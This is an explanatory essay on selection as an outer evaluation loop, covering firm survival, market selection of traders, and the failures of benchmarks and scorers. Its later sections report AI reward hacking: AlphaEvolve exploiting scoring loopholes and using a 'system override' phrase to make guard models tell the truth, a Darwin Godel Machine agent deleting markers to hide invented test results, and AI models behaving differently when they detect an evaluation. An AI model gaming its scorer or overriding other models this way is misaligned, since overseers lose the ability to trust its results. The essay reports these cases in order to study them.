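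Faster computers and better algorithms reduce that figure, and Branwen's essay points out that companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables. But more computing power doesn't help the planner decide what to maximise. Someone has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and do the same for every other pair of goods. A firm can compare what it would earn from each. In Shalizi's words, profit gives a firm an objective that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". The firm can ignore most of what happens elsewhere in the economy, which makes the calculation feasible. Planners of a whole economy can't use profit this way because they set the prices they would calculate it from.

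Planners also depend on reports from factory managers, who have reasons to lie about what their factories can produce. A market provides a separate check, because unwanted goods go unsold.

Even when a firm's objective is profit, the people in it have aims of their own. Shalizi calls it an achievement of social engineering when a firm acts as though it had a single goal. Its owners have to turn profit into targets and bonuses for employees, which is how a shop manager comes to sell milk below cost. Bankruptcy is supposed to limit how long such a mistake can last.

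### Survivors that act as if they maximised profit

Economists have long assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics have replied that managers lack the information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could do without the assumption, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He compared firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be driving, although none of them planned the route.

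The same reasoning can predict how an industry will respond to higher wages. Suppose every employer says that wages don't affect how many people they hire. Firms that happen to employ fewer people for each machine will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. The average firm will then use less labour, even if no firm has changed its methods.

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that selection justifies treating firms as if they maximised profit. Alchian had been careful not to go that far. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even when everyone is loafing. If three bakers can make a loaf for 90p, £1 and £1.10 and the price is £1.05, the first two survive, even if an untried method would cost 70p.

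A firm may also survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. So a firm's survival for a century is weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started at the same time.

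Sidney Winter raised a different objection in 1964. Selection can only favour a way of doing business if firms keep to it. If a firm profits from one pricing rule and then switches to another, those profits pay for the expansion of the second rule. In their 1982 book, Winter and Richard Nelson called a firm's persistent habits its *routines* and treated them as the equivalent of genes in biology. A successful firm expands by reproducing its routines in new plants, so the argument holds only if routines are stable and people can copy them.

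Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that Nelson and Winter found a case in which Friedman's conclusion holds. If firms reinvest their profits, prices stay fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, profit maximisers grow fastest and eventually dominate. But prices usually change as firms grow, and a different rule may then become the most profitable. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that an economy of this kind may never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

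A firm that maximises profit for its owners can still have a poor chance of surviving. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner proved this in 1999 for firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it.

Suppose a firm gains £1 million in 60% of years and loses £1 million in the others. It starts with £5 million, pays its owners everything above that, and closes when the money is gone. It is certain to fail eventually, after 74 years on average. An identical firm that never pays a dividend has an 87% chance of surviving for ever, but its owners get nothing. Selection for survival and selection for payments to owners are different outer criteria, and Friedman treats them as one.

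### How wealth moves to the more accurate trader

Selection among traders is easier to analyse than selection among firms, because a trader's wealth reflects past success and determines the trader's influence on prices, so no copying is necessary. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6 in every round. Ann believes this, while Ben believes the probability is 0.5. Each starts with £50 and bets all their money every round, dividing it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their beliefs. The winning bets share the whole pot in proportion to their size.

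In the first round Ann puts £30 on yes and £20 on no, and Ben puts £25 on each. If the event happens, Ann gets 30/55 of the £100 pot, or £54.55, and Ben gets £45.45. If it doesn't, Ann gets £44.44 and Ben £55.56. In every round, a yes multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a no multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is therefore

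0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give the general rule. If outcome s has true probability qₛ and a trader always puts a share αₛ of the money on it, the trader's error is

I(α) = Σ qₛ ln(qₛ/αₛ).

This is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the bets. In the long run, the log of the ratio between two traders' wealth changes each round by the difference between their errors. Ann's error is zero and Ben's is 0.020, so Ben's wealth relative to Ann's halves about every 34 rounds. If Ben started with 99 times as much money as Ann, it would take about 456 rounds for Ann to have 99 times as much as Ben. Selection takes far longer to remove smaller errors:

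| Ben's belief | Loss per round in log wealth | Rounds to halve Ben's relative wealth | Rounds from 99:1 for Ben to 99:1 for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.081 | 9 | 113 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 34 | 456 |
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 136 | 1,804 |
| 0.59 | 0.00021 | 3,345 | 44,300 |

For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error, so a belief half as far from the truth takes about four times as long to remove. At one bet per trading day, 456 rounds take less than two years, but a firm that tests one major decision a year would need more than four centuries.

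These are averages, and luck makes a large difference. If Ann and Ben start with equal wealth and Ben believes 0.5, Ben still has an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. If Ben starts with 99 times Ann's money, Ann still has less than 60% of the total after 456 rounds in about one case in six.

The price of a bet that pays £1 on yes is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. As the money moves from Ben to Ann, the price rises from 0.501 to 0.599. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that wealth shares in such a market change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. Each trader corresponds to a hypothesis, and the trader's share of the wealth corresponds to its probability given the results so far.

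So selection can't make the price more accurate than the best trader, and it can make the price worse. Suppose Ann leaves, and the remaining two traders have equal wealth and believe 0.5 and 0.7. The price starts out exactly right, at 0.6. But by the formula, 0.5 has a slightly smaller error than 0.7 (0.020 against 0.023), so the trader who believes 0.5 slowly gains almost all the wealth and the price falls towards 0.5. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the general problem. Opposite errors can cancel out in a crowd, and a market that selects the single most accurate trader loses that advantage.

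Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved more generally that among traders who choose how much to save and all give the same weight to the future, those who make inaccurate predictions are driven out. Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006 to every economy in which traders can bet on every possible outcome and total resources stay within fixed limits.

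### Traders who learn

Ann and Ben never change their minds. Easley and colleagues let traders learn, which adds an inner loop to the selection of traders by wealth. One of their traders is a Bayesian with a short list of possible probabilities. If the list includes the right one, this trader soon bets almost perfectly. Another has no list and estimates the probability from past results. For a yes-or-no event, this trader's total loss in log wealth grows roughly as ½ ln T over T rounds.

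This learner makes ever smaller mistakes, but its share of the wealth still goes to zero if the successful Bayesian is in the market. After 10,000 rounds, its wealth has fallen behind the Bayesian's by a factor of about 100. Because the outer loop compares traders with each other, even a good learner can lose almost all its share to one that learns slightly faster.

However, the Bayesian loses this advantage if the right answer is not on the list. If the list contains only 0.5 and 0.7, the Bayesian becomes convinced of 0.5 and loses 0.020 in log wealth every round, for ever. After 300 rounds the Bayesian has lost about 6, while the trader without a list has lost less than 3. Easley and colleagues also show that tiny random mistakes in weighing old evidence against new can ruin a Bayesian even when the right answer is on the list. They propose that a trader follow the Bayesian strategy but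 run the slower learner alongside it, and switch if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

### What saving, risk and missing markets change

The theorem's condition on saving is important. Suppose Ann spends 5% of her wealth each round and reinvests 95%, while Ben believes 0.5 and reinvests 98%. Ben gains ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.031 per round from saving and loses 0.020 from betting. Ben therefore ends up with almost all the money, and the price settles at 0.5. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*,

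ln β − I,

where β is the weight a trader gives to the next round relative to the present one. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. Since patience and accuracy count together, the market can select a wrong belief because it belongs to a patient person.

Taking too much risk can also ruin a trader with accurate beliefs. At a price of 0.55, a trader who knows that the probability is 0.6 gets the highest expected wealth by betting everything on yes. This multiplies wealth by 1.09 per round on average, compared with 1.01 for Ann's way of betting. But a single no leaves the trader with nothing, and the chance of avoiding a no for ten rounds is only 0.6%. The average is high because the few traders who do avoid it end up with enormous fortunes.

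This distinction is central to a dispute about *noise traders*, people who trade on signals that contain no information. In 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that such traders could earn higher expected returns than well-informed traders because they take more risk. In a second paper, they argued that noise traders could thrive as a group, since the lucky few would make up for those who failed. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley reply that this argument holds only with infinitely many traders. In any finite population, every noise trader's share eventually goes to zero, even if the trader was lucky at first.

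Attitudes to risk play no part in Blume and Easley's own theorem because it assumes that traders are so averse to having nothing left that they never stake everything. These attitudes do matter in an economy whose total wealth grows or shrinks fast enough.

The most serious exception arises when traders can't bet against a mistake. Blume and Easley construct an example with one asset that always doubles in value. One buyer knows this, and another wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because the asset seems more attractive, and both earn the same return on what they save. The realist starts with half of their combined wealth and has 1.7% of it ten rounds later. If the realist could buy a security that paid out whenever the asset only doubled, the optimist would lose money to the realist and eventually have almost nothing left.

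Most mistakes inside firms are of this kind. If a shop manager wrongly believes that loyalty cards increase profit, nobody can buy a security that pays out if the cards fail. Rivals can gain from the mistake only by running better shops, which takes much longer and depends on many other things.

*Replicator dynamics*, which biologists use to model competing types of animal, are another way to model the survival of poor reasoning. Each strategy spreads in proportion to how much better it does than average. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this to traders and finds that the survival of less rational traders depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other's payoffs, and on differences in the frictions the two groups face. Blume and Easley doubt that replicator dynamics describe how traders learn from one another, and would prefer models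 based on observed social learning.

### Productive firms and profitable firms

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that selection among them is slow or inaccurate. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow had found ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

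Plants keep part of their productivity lead from year to year. According to Syverson's survey, between 60% and 80% of a plant's difference from the average remains after one year. If it kept fading at the same rate, between 8% and 33% would remain after five years. Measurement errors make leads look less durable than they are, but plants clearly do change rank while the gap between the best and the worst stays wide.

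Part of the explanation is that bankruptcy depends on how much money a firm makes, and efficiency is only one way to make money. In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated efficiency from profitability for American plants that made simple products such as concrete, bread and petrol. The census recorded quantities as well as sales for these products, so the researchers could calculate how much each plant physically produced from its inputs and what price it charged.

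A concrete plant that makes 100 loads and sells them at $90 each takes in $9,000. Another plant uses the same inputs to make 90 loads, but takes in $9,900 because it sells them at $110 each, perhaps because it is closer to the building sites. The second plant is less productive but more profitable. Foster and colleagues found that both productivity and demand helped plants survive, and that differences in demand mattered more. Selection was on profitability, and physical productivity was only one part of that.

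They also found that new plants charged lower prices than established ones. Earlier studies had measured productivity by sales revenue, which made new plants look less efficient than they were. So the outer loop was bringing in better producers than economists had thought, even though it was not selecting directly for production.

More recent work suggests that the outer loop has weakened in the United States. In 2020 Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda reported that differences in productivity between businesses had grown since the 1980s, while employment had become less responsive to them. More productive businesses still grew more, but a given advantage in productivity brought less extra growth than before. In terms of the Price equation, variation in productivity increased while the slope relating productivity to success fell.

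### An experiment in Indian textile mills

Firms might differ in measured productivity because they have different machines, products or customers, not because the badly managed ones are making mistakes they could correct. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, published in 2013, on large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in each plant. In 14 plants they then spent four more months helping managers adopt practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines regularly and tracking stock. Six other plants got only the diagnosis.

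Productivity rose by 17% in the first year in the plants that got the full treatment, and within three years the firms that owned them were opening more plants. The firms had therefore been making correctable mistakes that competition had not corrected. Many owners had not heard of the practices or did not believe they would help.

The outer loop was weak because tariffs kept out foreign competitors and new firms struggled to raise money. Well-managed firms didn't take over the market either, because owners trusted only relatives to run a plant, which left those with small families little room to expand. The number of male family members predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

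### Do firms replicate?

Branwen argues that such gaps persist because firms don't replicate. Firms vary and go bankrupt, but a successful firm can't clone itself as a bacterium can, and a new division may be nothing like its parent. If firms did replicate, by this argument, descendants of one superb company would have taken over most industries by now.

Bloom and colleagues' 2020 follow-up study of the Indian mills supports part of this. About nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left. Many practices had spread from the treated plants to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study, so copying worked much better within firms than between them.

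Chains of shops depend on this kind of copying. In 2006 Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops that replaced much less productive ones. New branches of large national chains, which displaced independent shops, contributed disproportionately. This is selection with fairly high heredity, but the branch is the unit that replicates.

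Franchises show what happens when the copying is less exact. A franchisor sells other people the right to open a branch according to its manual, and these owners have some freedom to depart from it. In 2012 Winter, Gabriel Szulanski and colleagues studied a large American franchise and found that branches that sold products outside the standard range were more likely to fail. Struggling branches may have been quicker to experiment, so this doesn't prove that departing from the manual caused the failures.

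A firm also doesn't have to replicate to gain influence. If it doubles its output while a rival shrinks, its methods account for more of the industry, just as Ann's beliefs came to account for more of the market price. It can gain influence this way only if its routines still work at the larger size.

In Alchian's account, imitation plays the role of heredity among firms. Imitators look for features that successful firms have in common, and they may copy the wrong ones. A rival can see a shop's layout and prices but not how its staff decide what to order. Alchian saw an advantage in imperfect copying, because the copy sometimes turns out better than the original. But a practice whose benefits outsiders cannot see will spread slowly, however profitable it is.

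Branwen is right that whole firms copy themselves poorly and that good management spreads slowly between rivals. But the claim that corporations "don't evolve" goes too far, since branches and plants can copy a good deal from each other. Branwen also says that, apart from gains from new technology, the average corporation is hardly more efficient than one from 50 years ago. The essay gives no data for this, and the exception is large, because much of what a new branch copies is technology.

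### Subsidies and market power

Friedman argued that a firm that doesn't act like a profit maximiser will lose resources unless someone adds more from outside. János Kornai later called this exception a *soft budget constraint*, after watching socialist governments rescue state firms whatever losses they made. A manager who expects a rescue also has less reason to avoid losses, so subsidies can affect the inner learner as well as the outer loop.

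In the chain with two kinds of shop, careful shops left 1.2 successors and careless ones 0.8, and selection added 0.04 to the average quality focus. If subsidies to the careless shops, paid for by the careful ones, narrowed these figures to 1.1 and 0.9, selection would add only 0.02. That is too little to offset the managers' drift of 0.03, so the average quality focus would fall even though careful shops still left more successors.

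In 2008, Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap described something similar in Japan. During the 1990s, banks there kept lending to firms that could not repay them, partly to avoid admitting their own losses. These "zombie" firms held on to workers and customers. In industries with many of them, healthy firms invested less and created fewer jobs, and productivity grew more slowly.

A subsidy can also protect selection from random shocks. A lockdown may bankrupt a restaurant however well it is run. In France, government support helped to reduce corporate failures by more than a third in 2020. Mathieu Cros, Anne Epaulard and Philippe Martin found that low productivity and high debt still predicted which firms failed, much as they had in 2019. At least in the first year, then, the support weakened selection without changing its direction.

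Market power can keep a wasteful firm alive without outside help. If a firm spends £80 to make something that a competitor could make for £70, competition will push the price below £80 and the firm will lose money. If the firm has no competitor and charges £100, it makes £20 on each sale, and its accounts don't show that £10 of its costs were unnecessary.

Concrete is useful for testing whether competition removes inefficient firms, because it is heavy and sets quickly, so plants compete mainly with others nearby. In 2004 Syverson compared local American markets and found that where construction was denser, and customers could switch suppliers more easily, average productivity was higher and the least productive plants were missing. Elsewhere, inefficient plants could survive because their customers had few alternatives.

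## When the outer evaluation is wrong or can be gamed

A concrete plant with no rivals nearby can waste materials and stay open, but it can't fake the money in its bank account for long. Many outer loops rely on evaluations such as test scores, simulations and inspections, which are easier to get wrong than a bank balance. If the outermost evaluation is wrong, no loop above it corrects the mistake.

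In the chain of shops, the outer evaluation can fail in four ways. A shop may rank first by luck. The accounting software may record refunds as sales. A manager may keep the shop in order only during the week of the annual inspection. Or the figures may all be right, but profit may be the wrong thing to select for.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose 100 AI models all have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that each would get 70% right on an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck gives each model's score a standard deviation of

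√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 1.45 percentage points.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The top score will therefore be about 70 + 2.51 × 1.45 = 73.6%, although the model that gets it is no better than the rest. Its expected score on new questions is still 70%.

| Models tested | Best score on 1,000 questions | Best score on 10,000 questions |
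|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 74.7% | 71.5% |

Selection still helps if the models' true accuracies differ. If they vary as much as scores vary by chance, half of the winner's apparent lead is real, as with random errors in a reward model. The best of 100 models would then score about 75.1% and have a true accuracy of about 72.6% on average.

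### Using the same test again and again

Testing the winner on one new set of questions is enough to correct its score. The problem gets worse when developers use each score to decide what to try next, because information about the hidden answers then builds up in their work.

A team that knows nothing about a subject can still score well on a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions if it can submit many times and see its scores. It submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, keeps the sheets that scored above 50%, reverses every answer on the others, and takes a majority vote on each question. The resulting sheets agree with the hidden answers about 51.3% of the time on average, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 79%. The team would still get only about 50% on new questions.

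Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, splits its test data to protect the final rankings. Competitors see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and a second part decides the final ranking. *The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, points out that this leaves the public scores as unreliable as before. It proposes showing a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin.

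*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a *reusable holdout*. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can access the held-out data only through a program that compares a model's scores on the two datasets. If a model gets 75% on the training data and 74.8% on the held-out data, the program confirms only that the scores are close. If it gets 90% and 71%, the program returns the 71% with some random noise added. Developers therefore learn very little about the held-out data unless their model has overfitted, or learned accidents of the training data.

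With n held-out examples, the method can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted models it exposes grows no faster than n². Once the number of overfitted models passes that limit, the developers need new data. The guarantee also covers only data from the same source, so it doesn't help if the held-out examples are a poor guide to how people will use the model.

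### What happened when researchers made new tests

Researchers had good reason to worry about reused tests. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that Kaggle's final scores often showed significant overfitting. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants. The leader on the public leaderboard had adjusted settings semi-automatically to raise the public score, and that entry came eighth on the private data.

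In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this worry on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period, paid workers to check the labels as before, and ran models from the whole decade on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test photographs.

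If overfitting had caused the fall, recent models should have lost the most, since their developers had seen more scores. In fact they lost slightly less. The results closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%,

so a rise from 70% to 80% on the old photographs went with a rise from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones. The ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were simply a little harder. When they built another test from the photographs that the most workers had matched to the right label, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original.

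They could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount. Such overfitting would matter to someone who needs to know how often a classifier fails, but it would not affect selection, which uses only the ranking.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a later analysis of Kaggle which found that public rankings predicted private ones very well, but *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies contests with large gaps between the two. Overfitting through reusing test data seems to be real but usually small, probably because developers mostly submit serious attempts that resemble each other, unlike the team with the random answer sheets.

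Very small tests are more vulnerable to overfitting. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 unrelated systems could each solve 30% of such tasks, the luckiest would score about 48% on a set of 100.

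### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking members of the public to choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

 With 27 versions to choose from, a company benefits from luck as well as from real differences between them.

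Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models to measure the effect of luck alone. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

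Private testing also gave companies more of the public's questions to train on. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with similar questions, but helped little on other tasks. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The researchers mainly recommended that the site publish every score, which would at least let readers see how many attempts a winner had needed.

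### Programs that exploit their scorer

Retesting filters out programs that scored well by luck, but not those that exploit a fault in the scorer. These programs will get the same high score every time, so selection will spread them. This is another case of Goodhart's law, this time in the outer criterion.

The problem is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 attempt to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, which was suspicious for such a hard problem. The solutions exploited a fault in the simulator, where enormous braking forces overflowed the number format and were recorded as almost zero.

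AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring. For example, if a scorer checks only at certain points that a function is positive, a program can score higher with a function that dips below zero between them.

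Two of their side experiments used small, cheap language models inside the scorer. In one, a guessing game, programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to ask a model simple questions about it. The best programs found wordings that made the model reveal the function. The researchers then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, but its answers were still often wrong.

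The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. Cheap models played three guards, each with different rules about when to lie, and a program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee $110, but they earned only $83 because the guards couldn't follow them. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs outscored these correct solutions by using a trick. They told the guard that a system override required it to tell the truth, and they earned the full $110.

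In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve to study a procedure that repeatedly modifies a shape to remove its sharp or self-crossing points. The goal was to find a measure of complexity that eventually falls as the procedure runs, which would prove that the procedure ends. Some early programs used the number of steps the procedure had taken. A measure that counts down the steps always falls, whether or not the shape gets simpler.

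Bérczi removed such signals and required identical inputs to produce identical outputs. Logs and plots of each run also exposed perfect scores that came from weak test cases or faults in the scoring. One later function made no errors on 71 shapes, but Bérczi found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. The next round used 100 shapes, including the counterexamples, and produced a different function that made no errors on any of them. Passing 100 cases is not a proof, and Bérczi presents the result as a conjecture.

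*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own software. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop a language model from making up test results instead of running the tests. The software added markers whenever the model really used a tool, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scorer counted the result as invented. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the scorer could no longer detect invented results.

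The researchers could see this because they kept a record of every code change. They had also hidden the checking code from the agents, which made such exploits rarer but, as the perfect score showed, did not prevent them.

Newer benchmarks look for these faults deliberately. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on particle physics data, used nine deliberately flawed entries and ten hostile ones to check that none could beat an expert's analysis. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), an AI agent searches the complete record of each run for cheating, and the researchers check every case it reports. If they confirm that a run cheated, they discard the trained model and score the original one with the run's final software. Checking the reports protects honest entries from false accusations, but it can't find cheating that the agent missed.

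### Cars that recognised the test

An accurate measurement can also mislead if the thing being measured behaves differently outside the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The company later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these tests from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. During a test, it ran the car's full controls on nitrogen oxides. On the road it weakened them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the US limit.

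Suppose the emissions limit is 1. A compliant engine emits 0.9 both in the laboratory and on the road, while one rigged to pass the test emits 0.9 in the laboratory and 30 on the road. A regulator who selects by the laboratory test treats them alike. The test underestimates the rigged engine's road emissions by 29.1, and repeating it won't remove that bias.

The market could then favour an engine designed to cheat the test, because weaker emission controls can save fuel or treatment fluid, or reduce wear on the filters. Buyers notice those savings, but they can't see the extra nitrogen oxides.

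Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but an outer loop could produce similar software without anyone intending to cheat. If a search tried thousands of control programs and kept those with low laboratory emissions and good fuel economy, a program that happened to weaken the emissions controls whenever the steering wheel moved would do very well. AI models can also sometimes detect an evaluation, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

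Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The company admitted the deception only after regulators repeated the tests and threatened to withhold approval for its next models. From 2017 the European Union required road tests for new types of car, but at first it allowed them to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

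### An exact measure of the wrong thing

Branwen's essay calls death and bankruptcy "ground truth", and they are nearly perfect measures of survival, because a firm's continued existence is easy to check and hard to fake for long. But survival may have little to do with what people care about. A tobacco company can stay profitable for a century, with accurate accounts throughout, while its products kill many of its customers.

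Suppose half the shops in a chain treat customers honestly and the other half add small charges that customers never notice. Honest shops leave 0.9 successors each and dishonest ones 1.1. If h is 1 for an honest shop and 0 for a dishonest one, the Price equation gives

Cov(w, h) = ½(0.9 × 1) + ½(1.1 × 0) − 1 × 0.5 = −0.05.

The share of honest shops falls from 50% to 45% in one round and to about 12% after ten, even though the owner measures profit correctly every time. More accurate accounts would only make the decline more reliable, because fewer honest shops would survive by luck. Measuring profit over a longer period would help if customers eventually found out and left, but in this example they never do.

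Natural selection has the same limitation. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of her offspring survive to replace her and her mate. Selection favours laying so many eggs because doing so increases the number of survivors, and what the others experience before they die does not count.

So the outer loop is unbiased only with respect to survival. Someone who wants honest shops has to make survival depend on honesty, for instance through inspections and fines. A fine that reduced a dishonest shop's number of successors by more than 0.2 would reverse the selection, provided the inspectors can detect the charges.

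### What better evaluation can fix

Fresh tests reduce the errors that come from luck and from reusing the same test. For example, an engineer can choose the best of 100 models on one set of questions and report its score on another. But if the new test uses the same faulty scorer or is run in the same laboratory, an exploit that depends on that scorer or laboratory will work again.

Judging by later outcomes deals with many faults in the test. A regulator can measure cars that people have driven for years, and a bank can judge its lending rules by whether borrowers repay. But this requires the long waits discussed earlier, and it works only for outcomes that somebody measures. It can also miss rare failures. If a system fails in one use out of 1,000, an inspector has to observe about 3,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

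Several independent measures are harder to fool than one. If a worthless program has a 10% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it passes all three only once in 1,000 attempts. If all three checks miss the same faults, it may still pass once in ten. Selection makes this worse because it searches for programs that pass every check. Three copies of the same language model with different instructions are therefore weaker protection than a language model, a working test and a person.

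### Evaluators that improve

A fixed evaluation has another weakness. Once most candidates pass it, the scores no longer show which is best, and the outer loop has nothing to select on. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, from Cambridge and elsewhere, therefore improve the evaluators alongside the agents they judge. Their method works as follows:

1. Freeze one evaluator and use it to score all the agents until the next checkpoint.
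2. Meanwhile, produce new evaluators and test them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as scientific papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the checkpoint, replace the old evaluator only if a new one does better on the anchor.
4. Erase every score the old evaluator gave, and score old agents again only when the search returns to them.

The third step compares evaluators using a deliberately low estimate of each one's accuracy, which rises with more evidence. If that estimate is the 5th percentile, an evaluator that gets 9 of 10 examples right counts as 64% accurate, and one that gets 85 of 100 right counts as 78% accurate. This reduces the advantage of a lucky evaluator but doesn't remove it, because the step compares many evaluators on the same anchor.

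Erasing old scores matters when the evaluator changes, because they came from a different standard. In a control run that kept them, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking. Erasing scores requires rescoring, so each interval between checkpoints is longer than the last to limit the extra work. If the intervals double each time, the total rescoring is at most twice the number of evaluations in the whole search.

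On a coding benchmark, adding an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. This is the most convincing result, because the benchmark's own tests decided whether a task was solved. For writing scientific papers there is no such test, so Iacob and colleagues used four AI reviewers:

| Reviewer | Papers accepted, fixed evaluator | Papers accepted, evolving evaluators |
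|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 2% |
| DGM-H | 12% | 43% |
| HGM-H | 64% | 81% |
| Evolved, strict on AI text | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

Both searches used about the same amount of computation. All four reviewers accepted more papers from the second writer, although for Sakana the difference is well within the margin of error. But the reviewers disagreed enormously about the same papers, and no human reviewed them. The results show that the second writer is better at getting papers accepted by AI reviewers, but its papers may or may not be better.

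For mathematical proofs, the best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error. Fewer of the agent's proofs earned full marks (48.3% compared with 55.0%).

The method did correct one bias that the anchor had not revealed. The HGM-H reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After replacing a reviewer, the researchers rewarded its successors for rejecting AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions. But it was now too strict, accepting only 32% of the papers in a set where the true acceptance rate was 50%. The method also assumes that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

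In a shorter account of the work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor stops evaluators from drifting but also limits them to what it can measure. They suggest adding other objectives and keeping the anchor as a safeguard, but somebody then has to judge whether those objectives are good.

### Where the checking can stop

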